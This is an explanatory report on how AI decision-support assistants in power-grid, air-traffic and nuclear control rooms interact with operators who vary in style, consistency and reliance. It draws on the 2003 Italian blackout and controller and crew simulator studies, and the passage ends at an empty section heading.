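# Human-AI teaming in control rooms: how reliable an AI assistant is when operators behave differently

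## Control rooms and the AI assistants used in them

In a control room, a small trained staff monitors and controls a large technical system, usually from a distance. Power grids, nuclear plants, railways, chemical plants and air traffic services all run from such rooms. The staff are called operators, and they include air traffic controllers and grid dispatchers. For decades they have worked with screens, alarms, telephones and simulation programs. Laboratories, utilities and software companies are now adding AI assistants, software that can alert an operator, diagnose a fault, recommend an action or carry out a task the operator hands over. This arrangement is usually called human-AI teaming.

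The makers of an AI assistant can measure how often its answers are right. Measuring how often an operator and the assistant together keep the system safe is much harder, because operators behave differently. Two operators may solve the same problem in different ways, and either may ignore good advice or accept bad advice. How much this matters depends on the operators' tasks.

### An overloaded power line

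At 03:01 on 28 September 2003, a high-voltage line over the Lukmanier pass in Switzerland flashed over to a tree and disconnected. UCTE, the association of continental Europe's grid operators, reconstructs the next half hour in its *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004). Several automatic attempts to reconnect the line failed. A manual attempt at 03:08 also failed, because heavy loads on the remaining lines had pushed the voltages at the disconnected line's two ends too far out of step. The power it had carried shifted to the remaining lines and overloaded the neighbouring one over the San Bernardino pass.

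Too much current heats a line and makes it sag towards the trees. The investigators later calculated that this line could bear its overload for about fifteen minutes, but the operators did not know that. ETRANS, the Swiss coordination centre, had one operator on shift. At 03:11 ETRANS telephoned the Italian grid operator, GRTN, in Rome and asked it to import 300 MW less, roughly the amount by which Italy was exceeding its schedule of 6,400 MW. GRTN had done so by 03:21, but the reduction was too small. At 03:25 the San Bernardino line flashed over to a tree too. Within about twelve seconds the other links to Italy disconnected automatically, and two and a half minutes later the Italian grid collapsed. Sicily did not have all its power back until 21:40.

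Power grid operators see mostly numbers: the load on each line, the position of each breaker, the alarms and the forecasts. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) describes the desks at RTE, the French grid operator, as having dozens of screens, forecasts in five-minute steps for the next few hours, and a simulation tool in which operators try out a remedy by hand before they order it. They can switch lines to reroute the power, change what power stations produce, cut consumption by a few percent or draw on batteries. Switching is quick, while starting up a power station can take hours, and operators rely mainly on experience to know which remedy will work.

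The time available has a name in Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, a joint paper by grid, rail and air traffic organisations and university researchers. The "last time to decide" is the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. With the Swiss figures, the deadline was about 03:16 and the import cut took ten minutes from the phone call, so the last time to decide on that call was about 03:06. The call came five minutes later. (The line in fact held until 03:25, so the fifteen minutes were on the cautious side.)

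The Swiss operator could not act alone either. Mussi and colleagues write that a decision may involve other control centres, field crews, market participants and neighbouring grids, depending on the problem, and that operating rules name a lead operator in advance. In 2003 a stronger remedy was available in Italy, where pumps at storage plants were drawing about 3,500 MW. Italy customarily stopped them in an emergency if ETRANS asked, but no written agreement covered this. After a similar double failure in 2000, France, Switzerland and Italy had agreed a procedure that called for an exchange of faxes. The ETRANS operator sent no fax and did not ring the French. The Swiss energy office, SFOE, put more of the blame on Rome, which it thought had reacted too slowly. On UCTE's timeline, ten minutes passed before the call and ten after it, and 300 MW was too little to clear the overload.

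### Time and procedure in other control rooms

Grid operators are engineers whose work, according to RTE, involves more studying and adapting than following set scenarios. Operators in other industries' control rooms differ in how much time they have and how freely they can act. A train dispatcher has minutes to respond to an accident or a technical failure, and perhaps a few hours for a temporary obstruction. The dispatcher can change a train's speed, path or platform, but on a dense network each local change affects other trains. An air traffic controller who sees two aircraft converging may have even less time. The controller must keep the aircraft as far apart as the rules require, but can choose between a turn, a climb and a change of speed. Air traffic supervisors have the slower task of deciding when to split or merge airspace sectors, and Mussi and colleagues found no integrated tool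 to help them.

Nuclear plant operators have the least discretion. In an emergency, automatic protection handles the first seconds, and written procedures then prescribe much of the response step by step. Operators still have to recognise which procedure applies and notice when the plant does not respond as expected. Chemical plants fall in between. They have firm procedures for start-up, shutdown and emergencies, but keeping a process steady from day to day depends a good deal on each operator's own skill.

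An assistant's role depends on how much choice operators have. When a procedure fixes the action, the assistant can help just by finding the right page quickly. When operators choose the action themselves, a problem may have several right answers, and they weigh the software's recommendation against one they already have in mind.

### Four stages of automation

"Automating a control room" can mean very different things. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which human-factors researchers still use, divides the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. Each function has its own scale from fully manual to fully automatic, so a designer can automate one heavily and leave another manual.

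The Swiss grid was unevenly automated in 2003. Instruments gathered the data, and protective devices disconnected lines and shed load within seconds, without human approval. But one person with a telephone had to work out how long the line would last and choose a remedy. Most of the new assistants target these two tasks.

Parasuraman and colleagues write that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 essay by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, makes the point more sharply. It argues that engineers automate the routine part of a job because they can specify it, which leaves the operator with the rare and difficult part. That part demands more skill, but operators used to get their practice from the routine work. Marot and colleagues apply this argument to AI assistants. They warn that if an assistant's recommendations are persuasive,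 control-room staff may come to depend on them and gradually lose the close knowledge of their own stretch of grid that they would need when the assistant fails. They recommend regular training and continued problem-solving by hand. RTE had not yet built the assistant they were writing about, so their warning is a forecast from general principles.

Alarm filters belong mainly to the gathering stage, though they also do some analysis. A grid control room can receive on the order of 1,000 alarms an hour in ordinary bad weather, according to Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, a set of slides from the National Laboratory of the Rockies in the United States. The laboratory's alarm tool, SEA-IT, uses generative AI to sort alarms by place, priority and the time left to act. Software that searches manuals and past incident reports also gathers information, but about the industry's experience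 rather than the plant's current state.

Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, has a program called PRO-AID that diagnoses faults in plant equipment. Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* describes research there that adds a language model to explain the diagnosis to operators in plain terms. Argonne's *GridMind* describes a system of the same name for grid studies, which simulate events such as a line failure. The system consists of several AI agents, each with a speciality. One schedules power production. Another takes in a weather forecast, simulates a hurricane and checks which equipment could fail and how outages might spread. Language models coordinate the agents and communicate with the user, while established engineering programs do the calculations to keep invented numbers out of the answers.

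At the choosing stage, the assistant recommends a specific action, called an advisory. eGridGPT, also from the National Laboratory of the Rockies, combines language models with a digital twin, a running simulation of the actual grid, to give grid operators recommendations. GridOptions proposes ways to relieve congested lines. GAIA is a language model for dispatching power that, according to *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), "remains explicitly advisory" and leaves the final decision to the dispatcher.

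Some products span more than one stage. In Kroposki's example of SEA-IT at work, the operator begins by asking about some alarms. The tool reports lost measurements and offers to restart a data link, then reports overloaded lines and offers to rerun a calculation, then reports falling frequency and offers to change the output of power stations. The operator answers each offer with a yes or a no, and by the third is using the same keystroke to approve control actions.

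### What is in use in 2026

The widest deployment is in American nuclear plants, where the assistant is used mainly for work with documents. On 18 August 2026 the start-up Atomic Canyon and three industry bodies announced that the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) was available across the US nuclear fleet. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) identifies the industry bodies as the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the Electric Power Research Institute and the Nuclear Energy Institute, and lists Constellation Energy, which has the country's largest nuclear fleet, among the users.

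NIVA so far consists of two assistants. One uses regulatory guides, standards and technical reports to answer plain-language questions, and the other finds records of earlier events that resemble a current problem. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026), Atomic Canyon trained the underlying search models on more than 53 million pages from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and plants piloted the assistants for six months. A third assistant, for troubleshooting, would come closer to advising on live equipment. Austin's March 2026 slides, *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project*, describe it as a tool for drafting plans for degraded components or system conditions. The slides scheduled it for the second quarter of 2026, but in August it was still in development, with a pilot due later in the year.

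Atomic Canyon said the launch "moves AI in nuclear from pilot testing into everyday operational use". Independent reporting supports the claim of everyday use but qualifies "operational". IEEE Spectrum, in an article quoted at length in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), found that nearly all of the country's 94 reactors had been offered AI tools during the year and that most had accepted. It also found that the language models of NIVA and a competitor, Nuclearn, report to people and "don't go anywhere near power plant operations". Plants use them mainly for paperwork that shows compliance with regulations and records how faults are dealt with.

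Diablo Canyon in California, which in late 2024 became the first US nuclear plant to install generative AI on site, fits the same description. The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025) reported that the plant would use it to comply with regulations and that some lawmakers wanted more guardrails for later uses. The plant's owner hopes to cut document searches from hours to seconds. Communications of the ACM's *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power* repeats this goal but gives no measured result, and neither Axios nor World Nuclear News gives an error rate for NIVA. A retrieval tool can still do harm, since an engineer who gets the wrong precedent may plan the wrong repair, but hours or days usually pass and several other people are usually involved before anyone operates a valve.

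Live diagnosis is less advanced. As of April 2025, PRO-AID had not yet been deployed in a commercial nuclear plant, according to an article that Slashdot relayed. Halldale Group's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reports that by October 2026, Nuclearn and the simulator company GSE Solutions were building AI into the simulators that nuclear operators train on.

The language-model assistants for power grids are prototypes. Argonne's researchers tested the GridMind software on standard grid models, using language models from 2025, and reported that it "consistently produced correct results". When Kroposki presented eGridGPT, US security rules for critical infrastructure did not allow cloud services in grid control. Kroposki's laboratory therefore wants a model small enough to run on a utility's own machines, even on a laptop. The slides end with the open question of how to validate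 such a system's performance.

In *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, RTE engineers Picault and Goubet (2026) connect AI agents to the company's own simulator through 34 tools, which load a network, modify it, calculate its power flows and test it against failures. In early trials, some on networks of realistic size, an agent completed a multi-step study, but they have not yet run quantitative benchmarks. They observe that most demonstrations in the field use simplified cases, whereas real studies involve large networks, confidential data and strict procedures, and they list several problems to solve before operational use. Agents that choose switching actions themselves are also still in simulation. For example, *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (November 2026) tests its method on a simulated grid from *Learning to Run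 a Power Network*, a long-running competition.

In 2020, Marot and colleagues wrote that grid operators had little decision support of this kind. Mussi and colleagues, with RTE and the Dutch-German grid company TenneT among the contributors, wrote much the same in 2025. They report that railway companies are exploring both fully automatic rescheduling and shared decisions between dispatcher and AI. Air traffic planners aim for mixed human-AI teams in the long term.

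The examples of the fourth stage, acting, are demonstrations and plans, and none puts an AI in charge of a commercial reactor today. *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) reports that engineers at Purdue University adjusted a research reactor's power remotely and automatically in September 2026, a first for the United States. *Microsoft's $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center* (Larson, 2026) describes the company's $60 million partnership with the US Department of Energy, which includes AI for automated reactor control at the national laboratories. 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* covers a symposium of the International Atomic Energy Agency where speakers, including a senior Department of Energy official, sketched a future in which AI designs, builds and even runs nuclear plants.

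### Four ways in which operators diverge

If the Swiss operator had used an AI assistant that issued advisories in 2003, the assistant's designers would have had to account for four kinds of divergent behaviour.

Faced with the same overload, one operator might switch lines while another might ask for a change in generation, and both remedies might work. Experience adds to these differences between operators. According to Marot and colleagues, beginners reason slowly and with narrow attention and can miss new information, while experts act fast on intuition and can overlook the detail that makes a case unusual.

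An operator's preferences can also change over time. Someone who switched lines in spring may prefer to change generation in autumn, at the same loading, because a switching operation went badly in the meantime or because they have gained a better feel for the grid.

An operator overrides the assistant by rejecting, changing or replacing what it proposed. For example, the assistant recommends stopping pumps that draw 1,000 MW, but the operator asks Rome for 300 MW because that is the excess over the schedule. An override may be a mistake, or it may equally be based on something the software has no data on, such as a pump under repair.

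Operators rely on advice to different degrees. One runs every advisory through the simulator before acting on it, and another passes it straight on. As long as the advisories are right, both send the same orders, so their order logs look the same. Their orders differ when an advisory is wrong. Reliance here means how an operator acts on advice, and it can differ from trust, which is the operator's attitude towards the assistant.

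These differences are a problem for any assistant that learns while in use, such as the one Mussi and colleagues propose for congested grids, which would learn from its operators' feedback. The record of a rejected advisory does not by itself show why the operator rejected it. The advice may have been bad, or the operator may prefer another remedy that works as well, may have had a different preference last month, or may reject most advice from machines.

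### Accuracy and team reliability

Accuracy on a test set is the share of recorded or simulated cases in which the assistant gives a right answer. Team reliability is the probability that operator and assistant together keep the system safe. A simple formula connects the two. Let *p* be the probability that an advisory is right, *c* the probability that the team keeps the system safe when it is right, and *w* the same probability when it is wrong. Team reliability is then

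*R = p × c + (1 − p) × w*

*p* comes from a test set. The other two quantities depend on whether the operator acts on good advice in time, and whether the operator catches bad advice and still finds a remedy. The example below uses invented figures to apply the formula to two operators with the same assistant.

| Operator | Safe if the advisory is right (*c*) | Safe if it is wrong (*w*) | Team reliability at 95% accuracy | Team reliability at 60% accuracy |
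|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulates every advisory first | 80% | 70% | 79.5% | 76.0% |
| Acts on every advisory at once | 98% | 5% | 93.4% | 60.8% |

When the assistant is 95% accurate, the quick operator does better because the careful one sometimes runs out of time, but at 60% accuracy the careful operator does better. Each percentage point of accuracy adds *c − w* points to team reliability, or 0.93 of a point for the quick operator and 0.1 for the careful one. The same improvement in the software could therefore raise reliability a lot in one control room and very little in another.

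A fall from 95% to 60% is steep, but an assistant's accuracy does drop in situations unlike those it was trained on, a problem known as distribution shift. Kroposki recalls the Texas winter storm of February 2021, when demand peaked at 69 GW. The peak in a typical winter there is 57 GW, and the figure for an extreme winter was 67 GW. A test set from ordinary winters doesn't include days like this, when operators most want help.

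The three quantities are also less independent than the formula makes them look. Bainbridge's argument implies that *w* may fall as *p* rises, because an operator who almost never sees a wrong advisory gets little practice in catching one. A hard case that misleads the software may well mislead the operator too.

On the Swiss night, a correct countermeasure was available but did not save the Italian grid. European grid rules require that the loss of any single line not endanger the whole grid, and that a countermeasure be ready for each such loss. UCTE found that the grid complied at 03:00 because operators could use countermeasures outside Switzerland, above all stopping the Italian pumps. A hypothetical assistant that recommended stopping the pumps would therefore have given the correct answer on a test. But to save the Italian grid, one operator working alone at three in the morning would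 have had to read the advisory, trust it over the habit of asking for 300 MW, and persuade Rome to act within minutes on an unwritten practice.

Picault and Goubet make this distinction in their plans for testing at RTE. They want to check the tools alone, then the AI agents that use the tools, and finally, through user studies and focus groups, what happens when practitioners work with both. Only the last step, which they have not yet carried out, can provide evidence about *c* and *w*.

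## How operators differ from one another and from themselves

To measure how often operators reject good advice, researchers need advice they know is workable and the operator has no obvious reason to dislike. MUFASA, a European air traffic project, used the operators' own earlier decisions as the advice. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013) reported the experiment in a conference paper, *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, and Westin's doctoral thesis, *Strategic Conformance* (2017), describes it in full.

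### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Sixteen volunteers from the Shannon control centre in Ireland took part. Twelve handled en-route traffic, three were finishing their training for it and one worked in a tower. The group averaged 2.5 years of experience. Each volunteer worked through two-minute scenes of simulated traffic in which two aircraft would come too close unless the controller turned one of them or changed its speed. All aircraft flew at the same height and had to stay there. A coloured ring around the selected aircraft marked the headings that would lead to a conflict.

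In the first week, the controllers solved the conflicts without advice. The researchers spent the next two weeks turning the recordings into advisories. In the fourth week, the controllers worked the same traffic with an adviser they believed was automated. Half of the advisories replayed the controller's own earlier solution to that conflict, with the same aircraft, type of instruction and direction. Advice that matches how a particular operator would solve the problem is called conformal. The other half came from a colleague who had solved the conflict differently but safely. To disguise the repeats, the researchers rotated the traffic picture and renamed the exit points. Controllers said afterwards that they had not recognised their own solutions.

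The controllers accepted 75.0% of the conformal advisories, which replayed their own solutions, rejecting 64 of 256. They accepted 56.6% of the advisories based on colleagues' solutions. (These totals work out at 32 advisories per controller, although the thesis describes sixteen runs with advice for each.) They answered conformal advisories in 4.9 seconds on average, against 5.9 for the others. It made no detectable difference whether the software waited for approval or acted after fifteen seconds unless the controller vetoed it.

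Matching the advice to the controller therefore cut rejections from 43% to 25%, so differences in style between colleagues explain less than half of the rejections. In this setting, controllers would still have rejected one in four advisories from an assistant that copied their past decisions perfectly.

The experiment made rejection easy, because the researchers told the controllers that every advisory would solve the conflict, though not always in the best way, and encouraged them to look for a solution they preferred. A rejection could therefore reflect only a mild preference for another solution. Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of agreement. Controllers accepted 74.6% of advisories in heavy traffic and 57.0% in light traffic, a difference as large as that between their acceptance rates for their own solutions and for a colleague's. Westin suspects that under time pressure they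 did not fully evaluate the advice.

Controllers took 6.0 seconds on average to reject a replay of their own solution and 7.2 seconds to reject a colleague's. Westin had expected the opposite, since a solution far from one's own should be quick to dismiss. One explanation in the thesis is that some replays no longer matched the controller at all, because the controller had learned something since the first week or had never had a fixed way of solving that conflict.

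### Machine advice and unclear displays

In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (2015), the same researchers, Westin, Borst and Hilburn, tested three explanations for the rejected replays: controllers may be inconsistent, they may distrust machines, or the display may not have shown them why the advice made sense. They recruited fourteen people in Sweden, nine trainees about to start on-the-job training and five experienced controllers. All fourteen provided the data on consistency. The five controllers then took part in the test of distrust, and the nine trainees in the test of the display.

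To test for distrust, the researchers labelled some advisories as coming from an air traffic controller and others as coming from automation. Between them, the five controllers received twenty advisories and rejected one. Because they accepted almost everything, the experiment could not show whether the label mattered. In a questionnaire afterwards, the group slightly preferred the human adviser and rated the solutions under that label as somewhat safer and more like their own, although the solutions under both labels were the same. Two of the five said they had accepted advice they disagreed with, so acceptance rates in general may overstate how often operators agree with the advice.

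The display test compared the MUFASA ring, which shows the conflicts at an aircraft's current speed, with a fuller version that shows them at every speed the aircraft can fly. The nine trainees accepted 26 of 36 advisories, and the display made no difference to how many they accepted. They found the fuller version more cluttered but better for understanding why the software suggested a solution. They accepted 14 of 18 conformal advisories (77.8%) and 12 of 18 others (66.7%). This difference was in the same direction as MUFASA's but was not statistically significant.

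*Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* (2016) also reports an experiment with nine trainee controllers and two displays, in which conformal advice had no significant effect. Westin's thesis lists only one such experiment, so the two papers almost certainly describe the same nine people, and this report counts the papers as one result.

Neither test rules out the explanation it examined. Both displays already showed a good deal about the traffic, and neither gave the software's reason for choosing one solution over another. Unfamiliarity with the simulator may have mattered too. *An Investigation into the Use of Novel Conflict Detection and Resolution Automation*, by Borst, Westin and Hilburn, describes a 2012 pilot in which three retired controllers and two students used an early version of the ring without any advice. The controllers were sceptical of it and let aircraft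 come too close in half of the scenarios, while the students never did, though the controllers also had a lower-resolution screen. Some of the Shannon controllers' rejections may likewise reflect doubts about the tool.

### One conflict, four times

The consistency test described in *Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making Consistency and Consensus in Conflict Solution Performance* (Westin, Hilburn and Borst, 2015) produced the most informative data. Two aircraft approached the centre of a square sector at right angles, at the same speed and from the same distance, so neither was the obvious one to move. Each of the fourteen participants faced this conflict four times without advice, in mirrored versions and with unrelated scenes in between.

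Nearly everyone solved it by turning an aircraft; only six of the 56 solutions also used a change of speed. How consistent the participants were depends on what counts as the same solution. The researchers called a participant consistent if at least three of the four solutions matched, which is easy to achieve by chance when there are only two options. Of the sixteen possible sequences of four coin tosses, ten contain at least three heads or at least three tails, so about nine of fourteen people would pass by tossing a coin. The table compares the results with that baseline.

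| What had to stay the same | Same in at least three of four | Same in all four |
|---|---|---|
| Which aircraft the participant turned first | 6 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| Which aircraft ended up passing behind the other | 8 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Whether the turned aircraft went in front of the other or behind it | 11 of 14 | 6 of 14 |
| Expected from coin tosses | 8.75 of 14 | 1.75 of 14 |

Participants were clearly more consistent than chance only in choosing between going in front and going behind, mainly because six people made the same choice all four times. Seven participants usually went behind, four usually went in front, and the remaining three, all trainees, did each twice. On the other two measures, the group was about as consistent as chance would predict. When the researchers required the same aircraft, the same type of instruction and the same direction of turn, three participants met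 the standard and only one gave the identical answer every time. Westin and colleagues report that every participant was consistent by at least one of their definitions, but chance would produce a result close to that because several of the definitions were lenient.

These people seem to have followed a rule, such as "turn one aircraft behind the other", but filled in the details differently each time. Westin's thesis reaches a similar conclusion from the unaided solutions in all three experiments, including MUFASA. Controllers were consistent in the broad decision but not in the direction or exact angle of a turn. The MUFASA replays copied such details, so a controller could reject a replay while still following the same rule as in the first week. This makes inconsistency the best supported of the three explanations, though no one has tested it directly by asking controllers to solve a conflict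 afresh and then showing them their old solution. Westin and colleagues conclude only that individual variability could have caused the rejections, and add that MUFASA may have used the wrong definition of a controller's style.

Participants also varied in when they intervened. Eight of the fourteen stepped in within the same fifteen-second window on all four occasions, while the other six spread their interventions over 22 to 35 seconds. The conflict lasted only 104 seconds from the start of the scene to the loss of safe separation. An advisory timed to an operator's average intervention time would sometimes arrive after that operator had acted.

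Operators' stated preferences may not match what they do. In the simulator, one of the most common solutions to the conflict, at 34% of the total, was to turn one aircraft right so that it passed behind the other. When participants were later shown a picture of the conflict, nobody proposed sending that aircraft behind, and four said they would send the other one behind. An assistant set up from the questionnaire would have started with an inaccurate model of how this group resolves the conflict. The later MAHALO project tested advice matched to individual controllers.

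### A score for consistency

Counting matching solutions has a weakness besides chance. A controller who turned every aircraft ten degrees right, whatever the traffic, would be perfectly consistent and no use at all. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index deals with this by dividing two variances, a variance being the average squared distance of a set of numbers from their mean:

*index = variation across different cases ÷ variation across repeats of the same case*

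Suppose two controllers rate the difficulty of various traffic situations, and each situation comes up more than once. The first controller's ratings have a variance of 4 across different situations and 1 across repeats of the same situation, which gives an index of 4. The second controller's ratings have a variance of 4 in both respects, which gives an index of 1. They change as much when the traffic is the same as when it is different, so a single rating is a poor measure of the traffic's difficulty. The controller who always turns ten degrees right cannot score well, because those responses do not vary across cases.

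Westin and colleagues cite an earlier study that used the index and found that controllers were less consistent as traffic became more complex. They could not have calculated the index from their own experiment, because they analysed repeats of only one conflict and so had no value for the numerator.

An operator can score well and still be wrong, for example by reliably rating dangerous traffic as easy and easy traffic as dangerous. The index also needs numerical answers, such as ratings or angles, which a choice between two aircraft does not provide.

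### When the operator recognises the test

Any measure of this kind requires giving a controller the same case at least twice, and a controller who recognises it may repeat the earlier answer from memory instead of solving the problem again. In the example above, if memory halved the first controller's variation across repeats from 1 to 0.5, the index would double from 4 to 8 without any improvement in judgement. Recognition can also increase variation, if the controller remembers that the last solution went badly and tries another.

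Researchers disguise repeated scenarios so that operators don't recognise them. In *Preventing Scenario Recognition in Human-in-the-Loop Air Traffic Control Research*, De Rooij, Borst and colleagues (2023) found twenty air traffic studies describing their methods for doing this. Researchers rotated the traffic picture in fifteen of them, and in others they mirrored it, changed call signs or put unrelated scenes between the repeats. The MUFASA researchers combined rotation and new names with a two-week gap.

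An air traffic controller may look at the same scene differently when it is rotated. De Rooij and colleagues examined eye-tracking data from ten professional controllers at Maastricht, who had seen five still traffic scenes three times each in different orientations. The most consistent controllers looked first at the same aircraft in all three orientations for three of the scenes, and the least consistent did so for none. Controllers were most consistent on a scene where they usually looked first at an aircraft in the centre of the screen, which stays in place when the picture turns. They were least consistent on the scene with no aircraft near the centre.

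Rotation may create some of the inconsistency that researchers attribute to the operator. If it raised the variation across repeats from 1 to 2, the index in the example would fall from 4 to 2. De Rooij and colleagues cannot say how large the effect is, because no controller saw the same scene twice in the same orientation, and ordinary variation in where people look could account for the differences. The MUFASA and Swedish results are uncertain for the same reason. The direction of any error is also unknown, because undetected recognition of repeated scenes would make controllers look more consistent than they are, while rotation would make them look less consistent.

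### Nuclear crews with the same procedures

Nuclear operators have written procedures for emergencies. The best evidence on whether crews with such procedures act alike comes from a research simulator at Halden in Norway, where fourteen crews of three licensed operators worked through simulated accidents in 2006. The study tested the methods engineers use to predict how often operators fail, a field called human reliability analysis (HRA). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the overall results in 2014 in *The International HRA Empirical Study*.

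One accident was a total loss of feedwater, the water that the steam generators boil to carry heat away from the reactor. If the generators are about to run dry, the crew must open relief valves and pump cooling water directly into the reactor circuit, a last resort called bleed and feed. Under the procedure, they must start when the level in two of the three generators falls below 12%, or when the reactor pressure is high. In the basic version of the accident, all ten crews whose runs the researchers could analyse started bleed and feed in time.

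In the harder version, two of the three level gauges stuck at values above 12%, so the crews would never see the condition in the procedure come true. The procedure also had them try to restore the flow with another pump, which was too weak to succeed. Seven of the ten crews let the generators run dry before they started bleed and feed, and they got there by different routes:

- Two crews suspected the gauges but kept working on the pump. In one of them the operators thought that the levels were wrong and the supervisor disagreed.
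- Three crews read the current levels without calling up the trend curves, which would have shown two generators apparently ceasing to empty for no reason.
- Two crews had the curves on screen but were too absorbed in the procedure to react to them.

These crews started between 4 and 24 minutes after the steam generators were empty. Of the three crews that started in time, only one had worked out that the gauges were faulty. The other two acted on high reactor pressure, which they had caused themselves. One had started emergency injection early because it was unsure which procedure to use, and the other had failed to lower steam generator pressure as instructed.

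The experts who watched the runs considered more than whether a crew met the deadline, and they gave different ratings to two crews that both met it. The crew that had found the faulty gauges got a low rating because it waited too long after finding them. The crew that had started injection early got a good rating because injection adds a margin of safety, even though the crew had met the deadline partly by accident.

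The other accident was a burst tube in a steam generator, which lets radioactive water leak into the steam system. In the basic version, one of the fourteen crews missed the time limit for finding and isolating the leaking generator. In a harder version, where a steam pipe broke at the same moment and the radiation readings failed, seven missed it, though all of them eventually isolated the generator. Crews in the harder version reached the later step of lowering the reactor pressure between 28 minutes 38 seconds and 59 minutes 25 seconds after the tube burst.

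NRC attributes the differences partly to the way early events affect later ones. Crews moved through the procedures at different speeds and by different paths, and an early action changed the state of the plant and the timing of the next alarm. After ten minutes, two crews in the same accident could be looking at different readings. Some apparent differences in style are therefore differences in situation, and an assistant trained on such runs would have to track the plant's state to distinguish the two.

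Teamwork accounts for another part of the variation. In an earlier volume on the tube-rupture runs, NRC describes some supervisors as more democratic and others as more autocratic, and their plant had no clear goal for which style to use. The supervisors had between one and 25 years in the job. One crew spent five minutes in a meeting about a minor pump problem while it still had to lower the reactor pressure.

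The failure counts do not carry over to real plants. According to *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016), a later review of this study and a smaller American one, the hard scenarios would be rare in reality, and some time limits were stricter than those in ordinary risk studies. The crews were used to conventional panels, had about eight hours of preparation for Halden's screens, and lacked their usual turbine operator. The NRC thought the operator's absence made no significant difference in the tube-rupture runs, but counted it as extra workload in the harder feedwater runs. The study shows that crews differed from one another, but because each crew met each version of an accident only once, it does not show whether the same crew would have acted the same way a week later.

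### Error and adaptation

At Halden, following the procedure to the letter led to failure when the gauges stuck. The 2016 review describes operators who understood the goal of a step but still waited until conditions had worsened enough to match its exact wording. It explains that some operators cope with stress by thinking as little as possible. Departing from the text was useful in this case, and ten crews that all followed it literally would have acted consistently but too late.

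Crews that depart from the procedure do not always show good judgement, however. The crew that started injection early raised the pressure and triggered bleed and feed, which could have prevented it from restoring the normal water supply if a pump had recovered. In these cases, a departure is an adaptation rather than an error if the crew had noticed something true about the plant that the procedure did not cover.

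In the air traffic experiments, much of the variation was harmless, because a controller who alternates between two safe and about equally efficient turns is right each time. The consistency index still lowers that controller's score, but it doesn't lower the score of an operator who trusts a broken gauge the same way every time. The index is fair only when a repeated case has one best answer.

Logs can sometimes show whether an operator's second instruction was planned or was a repair. In 22 of the 56 Swedish runs, participants gave more than one instruction to the conflicting pair of aircraft. Some were sharing the delay by turning both aircraft a little, while others were probably repairing a first turn that had been too tight. A list of commands looks much the same in both cases, but in 13 runs the second instruction followed within ten seconds, often before the first aircraft had finished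 turning. Westin and colleagues take this as a sign of a plan. Software that learns from operators' inconsistent choices would need details like this timing to avoid copying the repairs.

Variation between operators can make handovers harder, even when it causes no problems for the operator on duty. When a controller hands over a sector in mid-shift, the colleague taking over has to understand what each aircraft is doing and why, which is easier if everyone works alike. Westin and colleagues raise this as an objection to their own idea of personalised advice. Operators may be more willing to accept advice adapted to them, but following it may make the traffic harder for the next operator to understand.

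## What happens when the operator departs from the assistant's plan

Many control-room problems take several actions to solve. A grid operator may have to reroute power at two substations, change the output of two power stations and later return the network to its normal layout. An assistant that plans such a sequence chooses each step to fit the ones before it. If the operator carries out only part of the sequence, the remaining steps may no longer fit.

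### From one override to the next

Suppose a power line is carrying 97% of its capacity and an assistant proposes five actions, five minutes apart. The first two switch equipment at two substations so that power flows around the loaded line. The third and fourth shift generation from one power station to another, and the fifth restores the first substation. The operator carries out the first action. A repair crew that the software has no record of is working at the second substation, so instead of the second action, the operator asks a power station to reduce its output.

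Only one of the two planned switching actions has now taken place. Many grid assistants are trained by reinforcement learning, practising by trial and error in a simulator to collect as much reward as possible. They learn mostly from the consequences of their own actions. In training, the second switch nearly always followed the first, so the assistant has little experience of a grid with only one of them. Its policy, the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation, still produces an advisory, but bases it on situations that only resemble the present one. If the advisory is poor, the operator has good reason to override again, which moves the grid further from anything in the training data.

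Even operators who usually cooperate will often depart from a long plan at some point. If an operator follows each of five steps with probability 0.8, regardless of what came before, the probability of following all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 0.95 per step it is 77%. At the acceptance rates from the MUFASA experiment, controllers would complete a five-step plan 24% of the time if every advisory replayed their own solution and 6% if every one came from a colleague, although those rates are for single advisories.

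The table below shows how this could affect the quality of advice. It uses invented accuracy figures, with an advisory being right 95% of the time while the operator is still following the plan and 60% of the time after a departure. It also assumes that the grid never returns to the plan.

| Advisory | Operator has followed every step so far | Average accuracy of this advisory |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 95.0% |
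| Second | 80% | 88.0% |
| Third | 64% | 82.4% |
| Fourth | 51% | 77.9% |
| Fifth | 41% | 74.3% |

The assistant's accuracy averages 84% over the five steps. A developer who tested it in a simulator that carries out every advisory would measure 95%.

Real operators' decisions are unlikely to be independent in this way. If four operators in five always follow the plan and the fifth never does, operators still accept each step 80% of the time, but they complete 80% of the plans instead of 33%. The grid may also return to a familiar state when demand falls in the evening. An operator who knows about the repair crew may well leave the grid in better condition than the plan would have.

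### Imitation errors and the length of the task

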